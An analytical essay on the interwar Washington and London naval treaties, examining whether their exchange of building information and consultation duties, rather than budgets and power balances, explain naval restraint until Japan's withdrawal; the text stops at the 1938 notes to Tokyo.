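# Transparency, Consultation and Reassurance in the Washington and London Naval Treaties

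## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the dispute over how they worked

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 was the first agreement by which the great powers limited the size of their own fleets. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, all victors in the First World War, agreed to scrap many of their battleships and, with a few exceptions, to lay down no new ones for ten years. Two later treaties, negotiated in London in 1930 and 1935–36, continued the system until Japan abandoned it. None of the treaties created an inspectorate or set a penalty for cheating. Historians and political scientists still disagree about why the scrapping nevertheless went ahead and why no new race in battleships began before the 1930s.

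The limits applied mainly to capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a large fleet. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, with a standard displacement of more than 10,000 tons or a gun above 8 inches in calibre. Standard displacement is the ship's weight when manned and equipped for sea, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers.

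The historian Roger Dingman recounts in a retrospective for the U.S. Naval Institute that before 1914, admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens believed a power had to keep building and modernising battleships to deter or defeat an enemy. The war raised doubts about this, as German submarines devastated British merchant shipping while the battle fleets met only once on a large scale, off Jutland, without a decisive result. Dingman thinks these doubts made statesmen more willing to listen to proposals for limitation. But navies still measured their strength in capital ships.

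### What the powers feared in 1921

American naval officers feared that they might have to fight Britain and Japan at once, because the two had been allies since 1902. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, quotes the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, as "reasonably certain" that Japan would join any war Britain undertook against the United States. The Board wanted a navy equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's, or equal to both combined if the alliance stayed in force. Congress was more worried about the cost. It voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah calling on President Warren Harding to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting naval spending.

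Britain ended the war with the world's strongest navy but expected the richer United States to overtake it. In *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest), John Maurer of the Naval War College describes discussions that Prime Minister David Lloyd George held in December 1920. Lloyd George feared the cost of a building race with the United States and feared that it would lead to war, as the race with Germany had. British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921. In *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021), Tadashi Nakatani adds that the Royal Navy could have finished only third if the race had continued.

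Japan feared an American fleet crossing the Pacific. It also feared bankruptcy, because its economy shrank by an estimated 8 per cent or more in 1921 while the navy was taking almost a third of the national budget.

France and Italy were weaker at sea and worried mostly about each other. White (1969), in *The French Navy and the Washington Conference*, records that the French navy came out of the war with obsolete ships, low morale and too little money. France needed the western Mediterranean to bring troops from North Africa in a future war, and Engvig, in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, shows that French planners saw Italy as a possible enemy there as early as 1919. Italy wanted as large a fleet as any other Mediterranean power. Neither could easily pay for battleships while repairing war damage, which is central to the account by two US Navy historians, Somogyi and Blanton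 (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*. Nakatani argues that the two joined the treaty because Britain did not want to be the only European state under a naval limit.

### The security dilemma at sea

The fears of the three largest navies reinforced one another. Scholars of international politics call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe.

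In August 1916, during the war in Europe, President Woodrow Wilson signed an act for a very large warship programme because he thought a dangerous world required a stronger navy. Japanese naval planners saw the same ships as a threat, because Japan's position in East Asia rested on its ability to deter or defeat an American offensive. They asked for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers as powerful as the American ones, and Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to about ¥484 million in 1921. The US Navy's General Board in turn cited Japanese sea power as a reason to build more, so the two countries could keep expanding their navies even if neither government wanted war.

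Fear was not the only motive on either side. Maurer explains in The National Interest that Japanese officers also wanted the sixteen ships because a fleet that kept the Americans at a distance would leave Japan free to follow a forward policy on the Asian mainland. Wilson, too, wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", which is more than self-defence requires. These other motives matter because information can calm a fear that rests on a mistake about the other side's intentions, but may only confirm the fear if the two sides want incompatible things.

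Mutual limits could resolve the part of the problem that came from alarm. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate at Washington, saw that if Japan accepted a ceiling, the Americans would have to reduce their own fleet, which would then threaten Japan less. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives this as one of his reasons for agreeing. The other was that he had concluded Japan could not afford to keep up.

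### What the 1922 treaty limited

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing to stop building capital ships at once and to scrap specific vessels, which he named. The General Board had suggested that the American and British battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese to 600,000. Hughes proposed roughly half those tonnages.

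The hardest bargaining was over Japan's share. Japanese naval staff calculated that they needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the Western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they insisted on 60 per cent. Katō accepted the lower figure in return for Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases on specified Pacific islands.

The treaty fixed these totals for capital ships, in standard displacement:

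| Power | Capital-ship replacement total (tons) |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

The proportions were 5:5:3 for the United States, the British Empire and Japan, and about 1.67 each for France and Italy. These were ceilings on replacement, so they would take full effect only as new ships replaced old ones. Some fleets stood above them at first. The British Empire, for instance, would still have 558,950 tons after the first round of scrapping and building. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate total limits, from 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire down to 60,000 each for France and Italy.

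The building holiday ran for ten years from 12 November 1921. During that time no party could lay the keel of a capital ship, that is, formally begin its construction, except in these cases:

- The British Empire could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each, and had to dispose of four older ones when they were complete.
- France and Italy could lay down new tonnage in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Engvig puts the French allowance during the holiday at 70,000 tons, with the same right for Italy.
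- Any party could replace a ship that it lost or that an accident destroyed, within its total.

The United States was also allowed to finish two ships of the West Virginia class, which required no new keels because they were already under construction.

The treaty set looser limits on cruisers, the medium-sized warships that scouted for the fleet and protected or raided trade. Any warship other than a capital ship or carrier was limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a power could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it wanted. In Engvig's view, the French delegates found parity with Italy humiliating but achieved their main aim by keeping numerical limits off the smaller vessels on which their Mediterranean strategy depended. Britain wanted many cruisers for its long sea routes and came to oppose numerical limits too.

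The 1922 Washington treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, required parties to send one another specified facts about replacement ships, but it contained no provision for inspection, no penalty for a breach and no procedure for accusing another party of one. Under Article XXI, a power could call a conference if it believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations after giving notice. Otherwise, a dissatisfied government could leave. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least the end of 1936 and required two years' notice of termination, and notice from a single party would end the treaty for all five.

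### From Washington to the second London conference

The Washington conference also produced the Four-Power Treaty on Pacific possessions, which replaced the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, and the Nine-Power Treaty on China. Four conferences dealt with naval limitation.

| Conference | Who signed | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 | United States, British Empire, France, Italy, Japan | Total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers; size and guns of individual ships, including cruisers |
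| Geneva, 20 June to 4 August 1927 | Nobody. The United States, Britain and Japan negotiated; France and Italy declined to take part | Nothing. The aim was to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| London, 21 January to 22 April 1930 | All five powers, but the new fleet limits applied only to the United States, the British Empire and Japan | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines; some further scrapping of capital ships |
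| London, 9 December 1935 to 25 March 1936 | United States, France, Britain and most of the Dominions. Japan walked out and Italy did not sign | Size and guns of individual ships, with no ceiling on total fleets |

The gap in the treaty's limits on cruisers explains why the second and third conferences were held. Navies soon adopted the largest cruiser the treaty allowed as their standard type. By 1927, on Braisted's figures, the British Empire was building thirteen of these cruisers, Japan had eight building or projected, and the United States had authorised eight and laid down two. The Geneva conference failed to agree on a limit, but the London conference of 1930 agreed on one.

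The system broke down over the lower limits set for Japan. Japanese forces occupied Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of the treaties gradually took influence from their supporters in the Japanese navy. In 1934 Japan gave formal notice that it would not continue under the existing limits. At the second London conference it demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates left on 15 January 1936. The remaining powers signed a weaker treaty with an escalator clause, which let a party exceed certain limits in response to building by other countries. In 1938 they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The remaining limits ended when war began in September 1939.

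### The dispute

The dispute is over whether the exchange of information and the duty to consult reduced the naval powers' fear of one another, or accompanied a restraint that had other causes, above all tight budgets and a balance of power that suited the leading navies.

The treaties worked best in the 1920s, when governments were anxious to save money and no great power was ready to challenge the others by force. They failed in the 1930s, after both conditions had changed, so the timing alone does not show how much the treaties themselves achieved. According to Dingman in the U.S. Naval Institute article, Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 1927 that reason and each country's economic circumstances really limited navies, and that treaty limits were welcome but unnecessary. Dingman also reports some agreement among present-day historians that the system promoted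 international harmony and cut defence spending, but that its effectiveness depended on circumstances that were favourable in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s. That still leaves open how much the treaties added while circumstances were favourable.

Opinion has also followed the politics of the day. Ernest May traces the changes in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). In the 1920s commentators praised Hughes for his boldness, but in the 1930s they came to regard the conference as wishful thinking. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who published the first serious history of the conference in 1940, argued that it prevented an arms race but left too much to goodwill, and that a future agreement would need to police what the parties did. In the early Cold War, sceptics used the same argument against loosely drawn plans for international control of nuclear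 weapons.

The argument for policing has a weakness as an explanation of how the system ended. Inspectors can expose a breach that a government is trying to hide, but Japan gave notice and withdrew openly, as the treaty allowed.

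## The institutionalist explanation and what it predicts

Institutionalists are political scientists who think that agreed rules and regular dealings can change what governments do, even when nobody enforces the rules. Their opponents, the realists, think that power and interests determine how far states cooperate and that a treaty mostly records the result. Both schools accept that no higher authority protects states from one another.

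### How a treaty could work without enforcement

Applied to navies, the institutionalist argument has four steps:

1. States arm partly because they are uncertain. A government that does not know what a rival is building, or why, has reason to assume the worst, because it cannot quickly enlarge a fleet that turns out to be too small.
2. Rules, information and repeated meetings reduce the uncertainty. Rules fix what counts as excessive building, information shows whether a rival is staying within them, and meetings let governments ask questions and give them a reputation to protect.
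3. A government that is less uncertain needs a smaller margin of safety, so it builds less, and its rivals then have less to fear.
4. Each government therefore has reasons of its own to keep the treaty, which can last without inspectors or penalties.

The general argument owes much to Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982), which asks why self-interested states would agree on shared rules at all. Junne's *Beyond regime theory* (1992) summarises the answer in Keohane's later work, which is that shared rules make it easier to get information and reach agreements. As a simple example, the Washington treaty defined standard displacement, so later negotiators did not have to argue over how to measure a ship's weight.

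Whether less uncertainty leads to less building depends on what governments want. Suppose a government must choose between building and restraint without knowing which its rival will choose, and it values the four possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters much.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

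This government likes mutual restraint best but fears being caught unprepared. If it puts the chance that its rival will build at 60 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 on average and building is worth 1.4, so it builds. If better information lowers the estimate to 30 per cent, holding back is worth 2.1 and building 1.7, so it holds back, even though nobody has threatened or punished anyone. Its choice changes at 50 per cent.

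Now suppose the government would rather be the only one to build, and values that outcome at 4 instead of 2. Building is then better by one point whatever the rival does, so a more accurate estimate does not change the government's choice. Information can then help only if the two sides expect to deal with each other for years. A government that breaks the agreement gains one point in each period before its rival responds, and loses two points in every later period in which both build. A battleship took years to finish, so early news that a keel had been laid would let the rival respond before the ship joined the fleet.

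Naval ratios are a hard case even then. Junne reports a German research group's ranking of conflicts by how easily they can end in agreement. Disputes in which each side wants a certain amount of something ranked as the easiest to settle. Those in which each side wants more of something than the other has, such as weapons, ranked near the hardest. Preliminary tests supported the ranking. The dispute over Japan's demand for 70 per cent of American strength was of the second kind. Japanese planners could know exactly how many battleships the United States had and still think the number too high.

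### What makes a set of rules a regime

Institutionalists call a lasting arrangement of this sort a regime. Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) gives the standard definition: "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. Principles are shared beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, such as the belief that unlimited building leads to war. Norms are general rights and obligations, and rules are specific instructions, such as the limit of 35,000 tons on a capital ship. The naval system's decision-making procedures included provisions for calling further conferences.

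Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, point out that these parts overlap. They also object to looser definitions that find a regime wherever states behave regularly, because the behaviour then becomes evidence for the rules that are supposed to explain it. A narrower definition avoids this circularity by counting only agreements among several states that set explicit rules for a particular field. The naval treaties easily meet this definition. Krasner adds that a regime must be more than a temporary bargain that changes with every shift in power or interest. The main dispute is whether the naval treaties met this further requirement.

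Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) distinguishes harmony from cooperation. Harmony exists when each government's selfish policy already suits the others, so none has to adjust. Cooperation requires governments to change what they would otherwise have done. If the naval powers of the 1920s would have stopped building battleships anyway because they could not afford them, they were in harmony and the treaty changed little. Churchill came close to this view in 1927 when he remarked that treaty limits were welcome but unnecessary.

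Haggard and Simmons measure a regime's strength by how well states comply when the rules conflict with their short-term interests. By that measure, years of compliance by governments that could not afford new battleships are weak evidence of a strong regime. The evidence would be much stronger if a government wanted a forbidden ship and could afford it, but still did not build it.

### Robert Jervis's conditions in 1922 and 1934

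Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, applied the idea to military affairs in his 1982 article "Security Regimes". He defines a security regime as the principles, rules and norms that let states restrain themselves in the belief that others will do the same. The restraint must go beyond short-run self-interest. Jervis thought such regimes were rarer than economic ones, because security is competitive, mistakes can be fatal and a state can seldom tell how much security it has or needs.

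His one clear example of a security regime was the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation and restraint among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars. He did not apply the term to American-Soviet relations in his own day, because he thought their rules reflected the two states' power and interests quite directly. In *From Balance to Concert*, Jervis (1985) later counted three concerts, in 1815–54, 1919–20 and 1945–46, and did not include the Washington system. A concert covers far more than warships, so he could still have considered the naval treaties a security regime, which is a less demanding category. But applying his four conditions to the treaties extends his argument.

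**The great powers must prefer regulation to looking after themselves.** This requires them to be reasonably satisfied with the existing order, or with changes they can obtain without a major war. All five were satisfied enough in 1922. According to the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), Hughes knew that the American public was tired of war and that Congress would not support a vigorous naval build-up. Japan and France disliked their ratios, but each got something it wanted in return. By 1934 Japan was no longer satisfied and insisted on equality with the two largest navies.

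**Each must believe that the others also value mutual security.** Hughes gave some grounds for this belief in 1921 by offering to scrap specific American ships. Scholars call such an offer a costly signal, since a state with hostile aims would be less willing to make it. The naval staffs on both sides were harder to persuade, and had argued over Japan's ratio with a war in the western Pacific in mind. The condition therefore held better among ministers than among admirals. In 1934 it hardly held at all, because Japan's conquest of Manchuria had given the other powers good reason to doubt Japan's aims.

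**One of Jervis's conditions is that no major power believes expansion is the best way to be safe.** He includes it because a state that expands for defensive reasons, for instance to put distance between itself and an enemy, can alarm its neighbours as much as a conqueror would. Some Japanese officers already wanted a free hand on the Asian mainland in 1922, but their government signed the Nine-Power Treaty on China, so official policy met the condition even though opinion in the armed services was divided. The condition no longer held after the Japanese army seized Manchuria.

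**War and arms competition must look expensive.** The evidence for this condition is strongest for 1922, when the World War was recent and both Britain and Japan feared what a race would cost. *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*, a Libertarian Institute opinion piece, describes a later split in the Japanese navy over this question. The Treaty Faction thought that 60 per cent was the best Japan could get and that a race with Britain or the United States was hopeless, while the Fleet Faction wanted to renounce the treaties and build. As the Fleet Faction rose, the officers most attentive to the cost of a race lost influence.

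American and British leaders had also become less afraid of a naval arms race. When the last conference failed in 1936, they were confident of beating Japan in one, according to Dingman's U.S. Naval Institute article. *The Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement".

Jervis's conditions fit the two dates well. In 1922 they held fully or in part for all five powers, and by 1934 Japan met none of them clearly. But three of the four describe what governments wanted or what they thought competition would cost, and a realist would expect cooperation under the same circumstances. The fit shows that conditions were right for a regime in 1922, but not that the regime changed anyone's behaviour once it existed.

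The factions also reveal a weakness in much of the theory. Junne complains that regime theorists, influenced by game theory, treat each state as a single actor with fixed preferences, as the table above does with its invented government. Japan's preferences changed because different people gained influence, and accurate figures on American shipbuilding could not prevent that unless they strengthened the Treaty Faction at home.

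### Emily Goldman and the political settlement

The political scientist Emily Goldman made the fullest case for the importance of the naval system as a whole. *Sunken Treaties* (Goldman 1994) follows the system from beginning to end and distinguishes two strategies of arms control. One combines limits on forces with the settlement of political disputes, and the other sets only technical limits. She argues that Cold War specialists had thought too narrowly about arms control because they looked almost only at the two superpowers and at nuclear weapons. She concludes from the interwar record that arms control could help to restructure relations between powers as well as regulate a military balance.

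The agreements of 1921–22 fit the political strategy, because the limits on battleships came with the treaties on China and the Pacific. The 1936 treaty was much closer to being purely technical, since it settled none of the disputes with Japan.

Goldman's thesis differs from those of Keohane and Jervis, although writers sometimes cite her alongside them. The publisher's summary of *Sunken Treaties* emphasizes political settlement and does not mention exchanges of building information or regular conferences. Her work therefore supports the broad claim that negotiation can change relations between rivals, but it does not show that information did so. It also suggests a rival explanation, in which the powers felt safer in the 1920s because they had settled their quarrels over alliances and China, and would have felt much the same without any figures on keels and tonnage.

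A reviewer in the *Journal of American History* called Goldman's book "an important interpretive contribution" to the debate on the Washington Conference. Another reviewer valued its attention to multilateral agreements and non-nuclear weapons. The publisher selected both remarks as praise for the book, so they are a poor guide to how widely specialists accepted the thesis.

Cold War scholars have since made similar arguments. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for a stable nuclear balance alone cannot explain the American-Soviet agreements of the 1960s and 1970s. In his account, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere came with an unwritten bargain that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. This is not evidence about navies, but the parallel makes Goldman's distinction harder to dismiss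 as peculiar to 1922.

### The realist reply

Realists begin with where an institution's rules come from. Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, argues that the rules of a security institution reflect the balance of power when states create it, and that they work for as long as they match that balance. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, explained most of international politics by the absence of a world government and the distribution of military and economic strength. In a mid-1990s article, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago used this reasoning to criticise the enthusiasm for institutions that followed the Cold War. As Choi summarises the realist position, institutions are by-products of what powerful states calculate to be in their interest, and states distrust even cooperation that benefits them because a rival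 may gain more from it.

On this view, the 5:5:3 ratio reflected the powers' relative naval and financial strength in 1921. The United States, the richest power, got parity with Britain, which had the strongest navy, while Japan, which could least afford an arms race, got the smallest share. Governments also tend to commit only to what they already intend to do, so a good compliance record may simply reflect careful drafting.

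The terms of the treaty may have produced calm without giving the navies better information about each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes two ways this could happen. Limits on battleships and fortified bases made it harder for either side to attack across the Pacific, so both could relax. The ratio also gave the United States and Britain a lasting advantage over Japan, which could deter Japan as long as they kept it. In both cases the navies were responding to ships and bases that they could largely have counted for themselves.

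Choi gives the most specific account of failure. In his theory, when economies grow at different rates, states that gain strength want new rules and those that lose it defend the old ones. Great powers can fight over this disagreement, so the most durable institution has a single great power and rules that mainly bind the weak. The naval treaties were close to the opposite, since they included five important naval powers and limited all of them. Choi does not study the treaties, but his theory implies that such a system would not survive a large change in relative strength.

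It is less clear that a change in strength destroyed the naval treaties. American and British leaders still expected to win a naval race in 1936, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive shift of power to Japan. The aims of Japan's leaders changed more than the balance of power did. A realist explanation based on interests therefore works better here than one based on power alone. But interests are harder to observe than fleets, and if the only evidence that a government's interests have changed is that it left the treaty, the explanation becomes as circular as the loose definitions of a regime.

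Institutionalists have two further answers. Choi, who agrees with realists about power shifts, asks why states would keep creating institutions that had no effect, and suggests that institutions give states information much as brands give it to consumers. Keohane argues that states can maintain a regime under less favourable conditions than they need to start one. The regime need not decay as fast as the original balance of power, because governments that discarded its rules and habits would have to rebuild them.

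In an article on arms control and the causes of war, Jervis notes that because nobody can change the number of great powers, analysts turned to policies that governments can choose, such as treaties. This explains why people study institutions, but it gives no reason to think that institutions work.

### Where the two accounts differ

Institutionalists and realists both expect a regime to fail when a major power stops wanting it, so the collapse of the naval treaty system doesn't show which explanation is right. The useful evidence comes from the years before the collapse, and much of it concerns decisions made inside governments. Haggard and Simmons complained in 1987 that few scholars had examined whether regimes matter, and said that an answer would require close study of such decisions within each country. For the naval treaties, this means studying staff papers and cabinet records as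 well as lists of ships.

Battleships and cruisers can be compared using the building records alone. The same governments, with the same budgets and rivals, accepted limits on total battleship tonnage in 1922 but left cruiser numbers free until 1930. If poverty explained all the restraint, they should have held back on both types. Instead they competed in cruisers, which suggests that the limits mattered. However, the comparison does not show that information mattered, and a realist can reply that navies simply spent on cruisers what they saved on battleships.

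The table sets out the main observations on which the accounts disagree.

| Evidence | Institutionalist prediction | Realist prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Naval staff papers of the 1920s | Planners use the exchanged figures, and their estimates of rivals become more accurate and less alarmed | Planners rely on their own intelligence and keep preparing for the same war |
| A power that can afford more ships than the rules allow | It usually stays within the limits, and its officials give the rules or the expected response of others as a reason | It exploits gaps in the rules, cheats or leaves once the gain is large enough |
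| The aftermath of a failed conference | Existing rules and contacts keep suspicion down and help the parties to reach a later agreement | Agreement returns only if governments, finances or relative strength have changed |
| A political crisis such as Manchuria | Governments use their duty to confer, and doing so affects their decisions | They confer if it suits them, and interests and available forces decide the outcome |
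| The approach of the breakdown | Restraint outlasts the conditions that produced it, and fear rises further once the exchange of information ends | Restraint ends soon after interests or power change, and a state stops sharing information because it has already decided to build |

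## Exchanging information about ships to be built

If information restrained the naval powers, its effect depended on which ships they had to report and how early. All three treaties required each party to notify the others of specified facts about new ships. The 1922 treaty did so in a short clause among its rules for replacing old ships. The 1936 treaty devoted eleven articles to notification and was the first of the three to name the exchange of information as one of its purposes in the preamble.

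### What each treaty required

The Washington rules covered few ships. Each party had to report the capital ships and aircraft carriers it built as replacements and, under Article XVI, any warship its shipyards built for a country outside the treaty. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States required each power to send this information "promptly" but set no deadline. The powers did not have to report on guns, although the treaty limited their calibre. There was also little to report during the building holiday, which the powers extended in 1930 to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy.

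The London treaty of 1930 extended notification to smaller warships, mainly cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The naval weapons website NavWeaps reproduces the text as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Article 10 required the parties to report a ship within a month of laying its keel and again within a month of completing it. Capital ships and carriers stayed under the Washington rules. The treaty exempted vessels of 600 tons or less, many auxiliaries, and slow ships of up to 2,000 tons without torpedoes or heavy guns. The duty formally applied to all five signatories, so France and Italy promised to report cruisers even though the treaty did not limit their total numbers.

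The 1936 rules, set out in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, put all the main types of warship under one system and required notice four months before the keel was laid, instead of afterwards.

| Treaty | Ships covered | Facts to report | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1922, Chapter II, Part 3, Section I(b), and Article XVI | Replacement capital ships and carriers; any warship under construction for a country outside the treaty | For replacements: names of the old ships, date of authorisation, dates of keel-laying and completion, standard displacement, main dimensions. For foreign orders: date of contract instead of the first two | "Promptly", with no deadline |
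| London 1930, Article 10 | Other warships, except small vessels and certain auxiliaries | Date of keel-laying or completion, type, standard displacement, main dimensions, calibre of the largest gun | Within one month after keel-laying, and again within one month after completion |
| London 1936, Articles 11–20 | Capital ships, carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines; simpler yearly lists for minor and auxiliary vessels | A yearly programme giving the number of ships of each type and the largest gun of each ship; then fifteen particulars for every ship | Programme in the first four months of the year; particulars at least four months before keel-laying; final details within one month after completion |

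The fifteen particulars of 1936 included the ship's dimensions, engine power, designed speed and fuel, its torpedo tubes, and the number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches and above. A foreign naval staff could use these to work out which of its own ships might catch or outgun the new one. The list did not include armour, so a government could keep the ship's protection secret. The treaty also provided no way to check the figures.

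Each January the parties also had to report important alterations to their ships, and any ships they had scrapped. A power that wanted to buy a warship had to declare the purchase and wait four months. If a shipyard in a treaty country built a warship for an outside government, the treaty country's government had to send the other parties the details.

### The four-month wait

Under Article 13 of the 1936 treaty, a government could not lay a ship's keel until four months after all the other parties had received both the yearly programme that included the ship and the list of its particulars. The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so the wait was 120 days. A document counted as received on the day a government gave it to the other parties' diplomats in its own capital, so the time they took to send it home did not prolong the wait.

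The table works through some cases.

| What the government does | Earliest keel |
|---|---|
| Delivers the programme and the particulars on 30 April 1938 | About 28 August 1938 |
| Delivers the programme on 31 January 1938 and the particulars on 1 March | About 29 June 1938 |
| Delivers both on 30 April 1938, then notifies an important change to the design on 1 August | About 29 November 1938 |
| Decides in June 1938 on a ship that is in no programme, and puts it in the next one on 1 January 1939 | About 1 May 1939 |

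In the third case, the change restarted the four-month wait under Article 16, so a government could not declare a modest ship, wait four months and then substitute a more powerful one just before work began. The last case follows from Article 17, which barred any ship that the government had not listed in a current or earlier programme.

Exchanging this information mattered more in 1936 than it would have in 1922, because there was no longer a limit on total fleet size. The chief American delegate called that omission regrettable but unavoidable when the treaty came up for ratification (Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). Each government's yearly programme was now the only check on numbers. A government could announce as many ships as it liked, but it could not easily add more later in the year.

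Article 26 let a party change its programme if new circumstances affected its security, but it had to explain the change, consult the others and wait three months. Building by another party within the treaty limits did not count as a new circumstance, so a government that disliked a rival's programme had to wait until its own next programme to respond. This would have slowed the cycle of alarm and counter-building that had driven the naval race before 1922. The rule also gave a small advantage to a government that waited until late April, since it could read the other programmes before settling its own, although it then had to start building later.

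The four-month wait had exceptions. A party that lost a ship by accident could begin a replacement as soon as the other parties had received the particulars. A party at war could suspend its obligations. A party that used the escalator clause to exceed the limits did not have to wait once the consultation period had ended, but it still had to send the particulars before laying a keel.

The treaty also took longer to come into force than its negotiators had planned. They had aimed for 1 January 1937, the day after the older treaties expired, and a protocol provided for a simpler exchange in case of delay. Each signatory would report a ship soon after laying its keel, giving roughly the facts required in 1930. This arrangement ended on 1 July 1937. According to a report from that month in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, the treaty was still not in force after mid-July,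 so for at least two weeks the signatories had no duty to tell one another anything about new ships.

### Confidential figures

The parties had to treat the information as confidential until the government that supplied it published it. This made disclosure easier, because a government could give another navy figures that it did not want its own critics, or countries outside the treaty, to see. But confidentiality also kept newspapers and legislators from examining the figures or citing a rival's modest plans as a reason to spend less at home.

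Governments also learned much from public announcements. The US Congress had approved the first funds for two new battleships on condition that the President found that another signatory of the 1930 treaty had begun building replacements. An American statement reproduced on the website ibiblio cites a speech of 29 July 1936 in which Britain's navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, announced that his government had ordered two battleships, which gave the United States a reason to build.

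The negotiators wanted notification to outlast the treaty, which was due to expire at the end of 1942. In an Additional Protocol, printed with the National Library of New Zealand's *Protocol of Signature* (1936), they expressed the hope that governments would continue the system by international agreement. This hope was not binding, but it is notable because Article 29 of the treaty declared that none of its provisions should be a precedent for a later treaty.

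### The gaps in coverage

Notification can explain little of the calm of the 1920s. The Washington treaty required notice mainly for ships that it had already stopped most of the powers from building. Navies were competing in cruisers and submarines, which a power did not have to report when it built them for itself. According to Pen and Sword's description of *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular built these types to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. Governments had to learn about this most active part of naval building from published budgets, newspapers and their naval attachés.

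The strongest system also came too late to include Japan, the power that most worried Britain and the United States. Japan had walked out of the second London conference ten weeks before Britain, France and the United States signed the four-month rule, so it never had to announce a yearly programme or wait before laying a keel. For cruisers, destroyers and submarines, Japan never accepted more than the 1930 duty to report a ship within a month of starting it.

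An institutionalist can reply that notice was still useful after work had started, because a large warship took long enough to build that a rival had time to respond. The years from 1930 to 1936 are the fairest test of notification, because Japan was still a party and the rules covered cruisers. In the middle of that period, Japan gave notice of withdrawal because it objected to its permitted share, which accurate reports could not change. This is evidence against the strong claim that information keeps a regime in place, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that information prevents needless alarm between governments that accept the limits.

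### Germany and the Soviet Union in 1937

In July 1937 Britain extended the system to Germany and the Soviet Union by signing a separate agreement with each. Both agreements limited the size and guns of ships and provided for an exchange of building information modelled on the 1936 treaty's. Britain negotiated them together because Germany would sign only if the Soviet Union accepted similar terms. They came into force on 4 November 1937, according to The Press' *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937). Since each was with Britain alone, neither required Germany and the Soviet Union to inform each other.

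According to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Treaties* (1937), the Soviet Union won an exemption from giving information about ships that it built and kept in the Far East. If Japan, which had stayed outside the system, exceeded the treaty limits, the Soviet Union could do the same there after notifying Britain. It could also put larger guns on seven new cruisers because of what Japan was building. Japan's absence therefore weakened the system's hold on a power that had joined.

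Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, welcomed the agreements in an article archived in Papers Past. He expected them to remove much of "the sinister element of secrecy" from naval preparations, though he also observed that they coincided with an almost world-wide expansion of navies.

The arrangement with Germany lasted less than two years. In April 1939 the German government declared in a memorandum that the duty to exchange information had lapsed (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). It argued that the exchange depended on "open confidence" between the two countries and that British policy had destroyed this confidence. Germany was claiming that confidence had to come before the exchange of information, whereas in the institutionalist account information helps to create confidence. The claim was convenient for a government preparing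 for war, but it shows how easily a party could stop sending information once political relations broke down.

### Japan's refusal in 1938

Japan's duty to report had ended with the older treaties. In June 1937 Alfred Duff Cooper, Hoare's successor as navy minister, told Parliament that Britain and Japan would exchange no naval information, according to Papers Past's *Naval Armament Programmes*. The American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, doubted that Japanese naval officials would reveal anything about their programme. In a telegram around the end of 1936, he advised Washington that a formal diplomatic inquiry was the only satisfactory way to find out.

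By early 1938 there were rumours about the size of Japanese battleships. A member of the British Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, while the American magazine Time mentioned 46,000. Britain, France and the United States sent separate notes to Tokyo on 5 February. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that under the terms of these notes, the three governments would resume their freedom to build larger ships unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded (Hansard, 1938).

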